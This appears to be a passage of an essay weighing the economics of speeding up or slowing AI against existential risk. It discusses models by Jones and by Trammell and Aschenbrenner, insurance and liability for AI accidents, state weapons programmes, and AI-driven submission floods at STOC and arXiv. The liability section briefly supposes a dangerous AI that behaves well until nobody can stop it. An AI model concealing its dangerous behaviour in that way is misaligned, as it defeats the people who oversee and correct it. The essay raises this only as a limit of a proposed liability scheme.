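The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen makes a more urgent case for speed in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He argues that AI could prevent many deaths, so slowing it down is "a form of murder" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). He also believes that free markets lift people out of poverty and will keep technology advancing indefinitely. In a second article, Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously proposing to slow AI in medicine. It also asked about the lives that AI might end.

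A model by the Stanford economist Charles Jones supports Andreessen's point about lives more strongly than his point about wealth. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) first imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in each year of use. An average American values a year of life at about six years' worth of consumption. The risk from another year of AI is therefore equivalent to losing 6 percent of a year's consumption (1 percent × 6), which is less than the 10 percent gain, so the AI is worth using for another year.

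As people get richer, they value their lives more relative to extra consumption. They should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because the harm from the risk then equals the benefit of the growth. How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| What each doubling of consumption adds to well-being | Years of AI use | Final consumption | Chance of extinction |
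|---|---|---|---|
| **The same amount every time** | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| **Half as much as the last doubling** | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |

A yearly risk of 2 percent instead of 1 costs 12 percent of consumption from the start, and people should not use the AI at all under either assumption. Jones made up both risk figures to show how the answer changes. Economists often prefer an assumption closer to the one in the second row. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise finds that a planner with such preferences tolerates very little existential risk, however fast AI makes the economy grow.

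In a second version, everyone faces the risk once, when they adopt the AI. With the preferences in the second row, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9 percent for growth of 10 percent a year. Even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1 percent. But if the AI also halved the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 to 200 years, they should accept a risk of up to 29 percent. The limit is higher because extra years of life keep their value, while extra money matters less as people get richer.

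The second version compares adopting AI now with never adopting it, so it doesn't show that a delay would be wrong. Jones suggests that waiting may be best while the risk is still falling. If AI would cut the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, a year's delay would lead to about 40 million more deaths in a world of 8 billion people. Cutting the risk of extinction by half a percentage point would save as many lives on average, not counting future generations. On these figures, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts that risk by more than half a percentage point.

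Jones also assumes that one planner decides for everyone. In the first version, even under the most permissive result, the planner stops at some point, and competing developers would need some way to make one another stop.

### Whether faster is safer

Some recent accelerationists argue that faster technological progress would reduce existential risk. *Faster, Please!* relies on a model by the economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who also fears that China could build superintelligence first. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), they begin by noting that stopping technology would leave us with the dangers we already have. If even a small yearly risk of nuclear war continues long enough, such a war becomes almost certain.

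Suppose the world faces a yearly risk of 0.1 percent for the next 50 years, then 0.3 percent for a century, and almost none after that because defences have improved. Its chance of survival is about 70 percent. If all technology advances twice as fast, each period lasts half as long and the chance rises to 84 percent. People would reach the more dangerous period 25 years earlier, so progress would seem to make them less safe.

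Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that richer societies can afford more safety. In their main example, doubling technology doubles the risk if people consume all the gains. If they consume no more than before and spend all the gains on safety, the risk halves. If they consume 41 percent more and spend the rest on safety, the risk stays the same. As extra consumption becomes less valuable, people choose more safety, and the yearly risk rises for a while and then falls.

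In a simulation that starts from a risk of 0.1 percent a year today, the risk peaks in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ahead ten years would avoid the coming decade's risk, about 1.1 percent in total, and raise the chance of survival by 0.7 percentage points. This benefit is small, but it comes on top of ten years' worth of economic growth.

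The result depends on dangerous and protective technologies advancing together, so faster AI development would not help much if methods for controlling AI didn't keep up. A comment on an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, raises the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that work on unsafe AI is easier to divide among many teams than work on safe AI. If so, a general acceleration would help work on unsafe AI more.

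Speed also helps less if the danger comes from inventing technologies rather than from having them. If each invention carries a fixed risk, inventing faster brings the same total risk sooner. If doubling the speed of research quadruples the yearly risk, perhaps because there is less time for testing, the total risk doubles. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that the effect of speed is uncertain in such cases.

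Finally, the extra wealth makes people safer only if governments spend it well. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume a planner who balances safety against consumption for everyone, and they accept that bad enough policy could reverse the result. A race is a likely cause of bad policy, because a country that spends more on safety may fall behind. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also write that their paper is not a case against regulation, and cite Andreessen's manifesto as a view it doesn't support. In their model, strict regulation is one of the main ways growth reduces risk.

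*Existential Risk and Growth*, in its newer version by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), finds that the safest rate of technological growth is usually above zero and may be high. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to stop all progress. But it also implies that technology could grow too fast, and we don't know whether AI developers have already exceeded the safest rate. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses similar models to argue for giving safety more weight than faster growth.

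### When safety pays

Defenders of markets also point out that customers, insurers and courts can make carelessness expensive. Steam boilers often exploded in the nineteenth century. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured because preventing explosions saved it money. A hospital or bank that buys AI has a similar reason to demand evidence that the system is safe.

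Insurance works best when accidents are frequent and separate. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms for £1 million each, and each has a 1 percent chance of an AI accident in a year. If the accidents are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about £100 million a year. If all the firms use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the average yearly cost is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and £10 billion in the year the model fails. It may go bankrupt or refuse to offer the insurance. American insurers were so wary of nuclear power in the 1950s that Congress limited the industry's liability and promised public money for large accidents.

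The price of insurance against human extinction would contain no information about the risk, because nobody would be left to claim. A company could sell cover for a penny, since it would never have to pay. Court penalties would not reflect the full risk either, as in the earlier example of a firm that could lose only what it owned.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed making firms pay extra after small accidents that could have been catastrophic. If one in 100,000 such accidents would cause £1 trillion of harm, a court could add £10 million to the damages for each accident. Firms would then pay for the risk of a catastrophe before it happened, because afterwards there might be nobody alive to collect damages. But the court would have to estimate the one-in-100,000 chance, and the method fails if a dangerous AI behaves well until nobody can stop it.

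### Dangers that states made

Governments, not private firms, started the nuclear arms race, and by the mid-1980s they had about 70,000 warheads. American contractors did make money from it and lobbied for more weapons.

The Soviet biological weapons programme is an even clearer case. After signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons, the government set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories that posed as a civilian drug business. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. The state owned the plant and controlled the courts and newspapers, so the victims had little chance of finding out what had happened or suing.

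This supports the defenders' fear of concentrated power more than it shows that markets are safe. In 1984 a gas leak from a plant run by an American company's subsidiary in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, even though India had independent courts and a free press.

The Soviet programme also grew out of rivalry. President Nixon had ended America's offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, but Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who moved to the United States, said he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were still secretly making such weapons. They were racing a rival that had already stopped. Fudenberg and Koh describe this danger when one side can't see what the other is doing. AI adds market competition to this kind of rivalry, since private companies build it for profit while governments urge them to beat other countries.

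### Too many papers

Academic publishing is a less dangerous example of automation combined with competition outside an ordinary market. Researchers earn little or nothing directly from a paper, but they compete for jobs, grants and prestige. Each extra paper helps its author but takes up the time of shared reviewers, much as an extra cow uses up grass on a common pasture.

The STOC conference on theoretical computer science received about 800 submissions a year in 2025 and 2026. Its organisers say AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. For 2027 they limited each author to five papers, published every submission with its authors' names, and required a video of an author explaining the work. They expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions with these rules, and perhaps many more without them. STOC's public list shows 1,665, about 17 for each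 of the 99 committee members, up from about eight.

We can't tell how many there would have been without the rules. The rules also have drawbacks. Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026) predicts that the video will discourage people from generating papers with a few prompts, but warns that it could count against authors who aren't native English speakers.

The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before formal review, also tried a limit. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) explains that AI has removed the natural limit on how many papers people can write. Monthly submissions had almost doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. From 1 October, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month. The blogger telescoper (2026) noticed that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors can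 take turns submitting.

Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions that October. The cap may still have helped a little. October has one more day than September, and submissions per day rose by only about 1 percent, compared with an average of nearly 3 percent a month over the previous two years.

The scientist Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv is limiting how much science enters the record each month to what its volunteer moderators have time to check. This is a fair complaint if many of the extra papers are good, since AI can help people make real discoveries. Finding faster ways to check papers would be better than keeping good ones out, but arXiv says it needs the limit partly to gain time to improve its moderation.

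SocArXiv, a smaller server for the social sciences, went further and stopped accepting most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025 while it wrote a policy, according to its director, Cohen (2026). This was easier for SocArXiv than for a company, because it wanted some authors to go elsewhere, while a company would have lost customers to its rivals. But the authors were still competing with one another and could take their papers to other servers.
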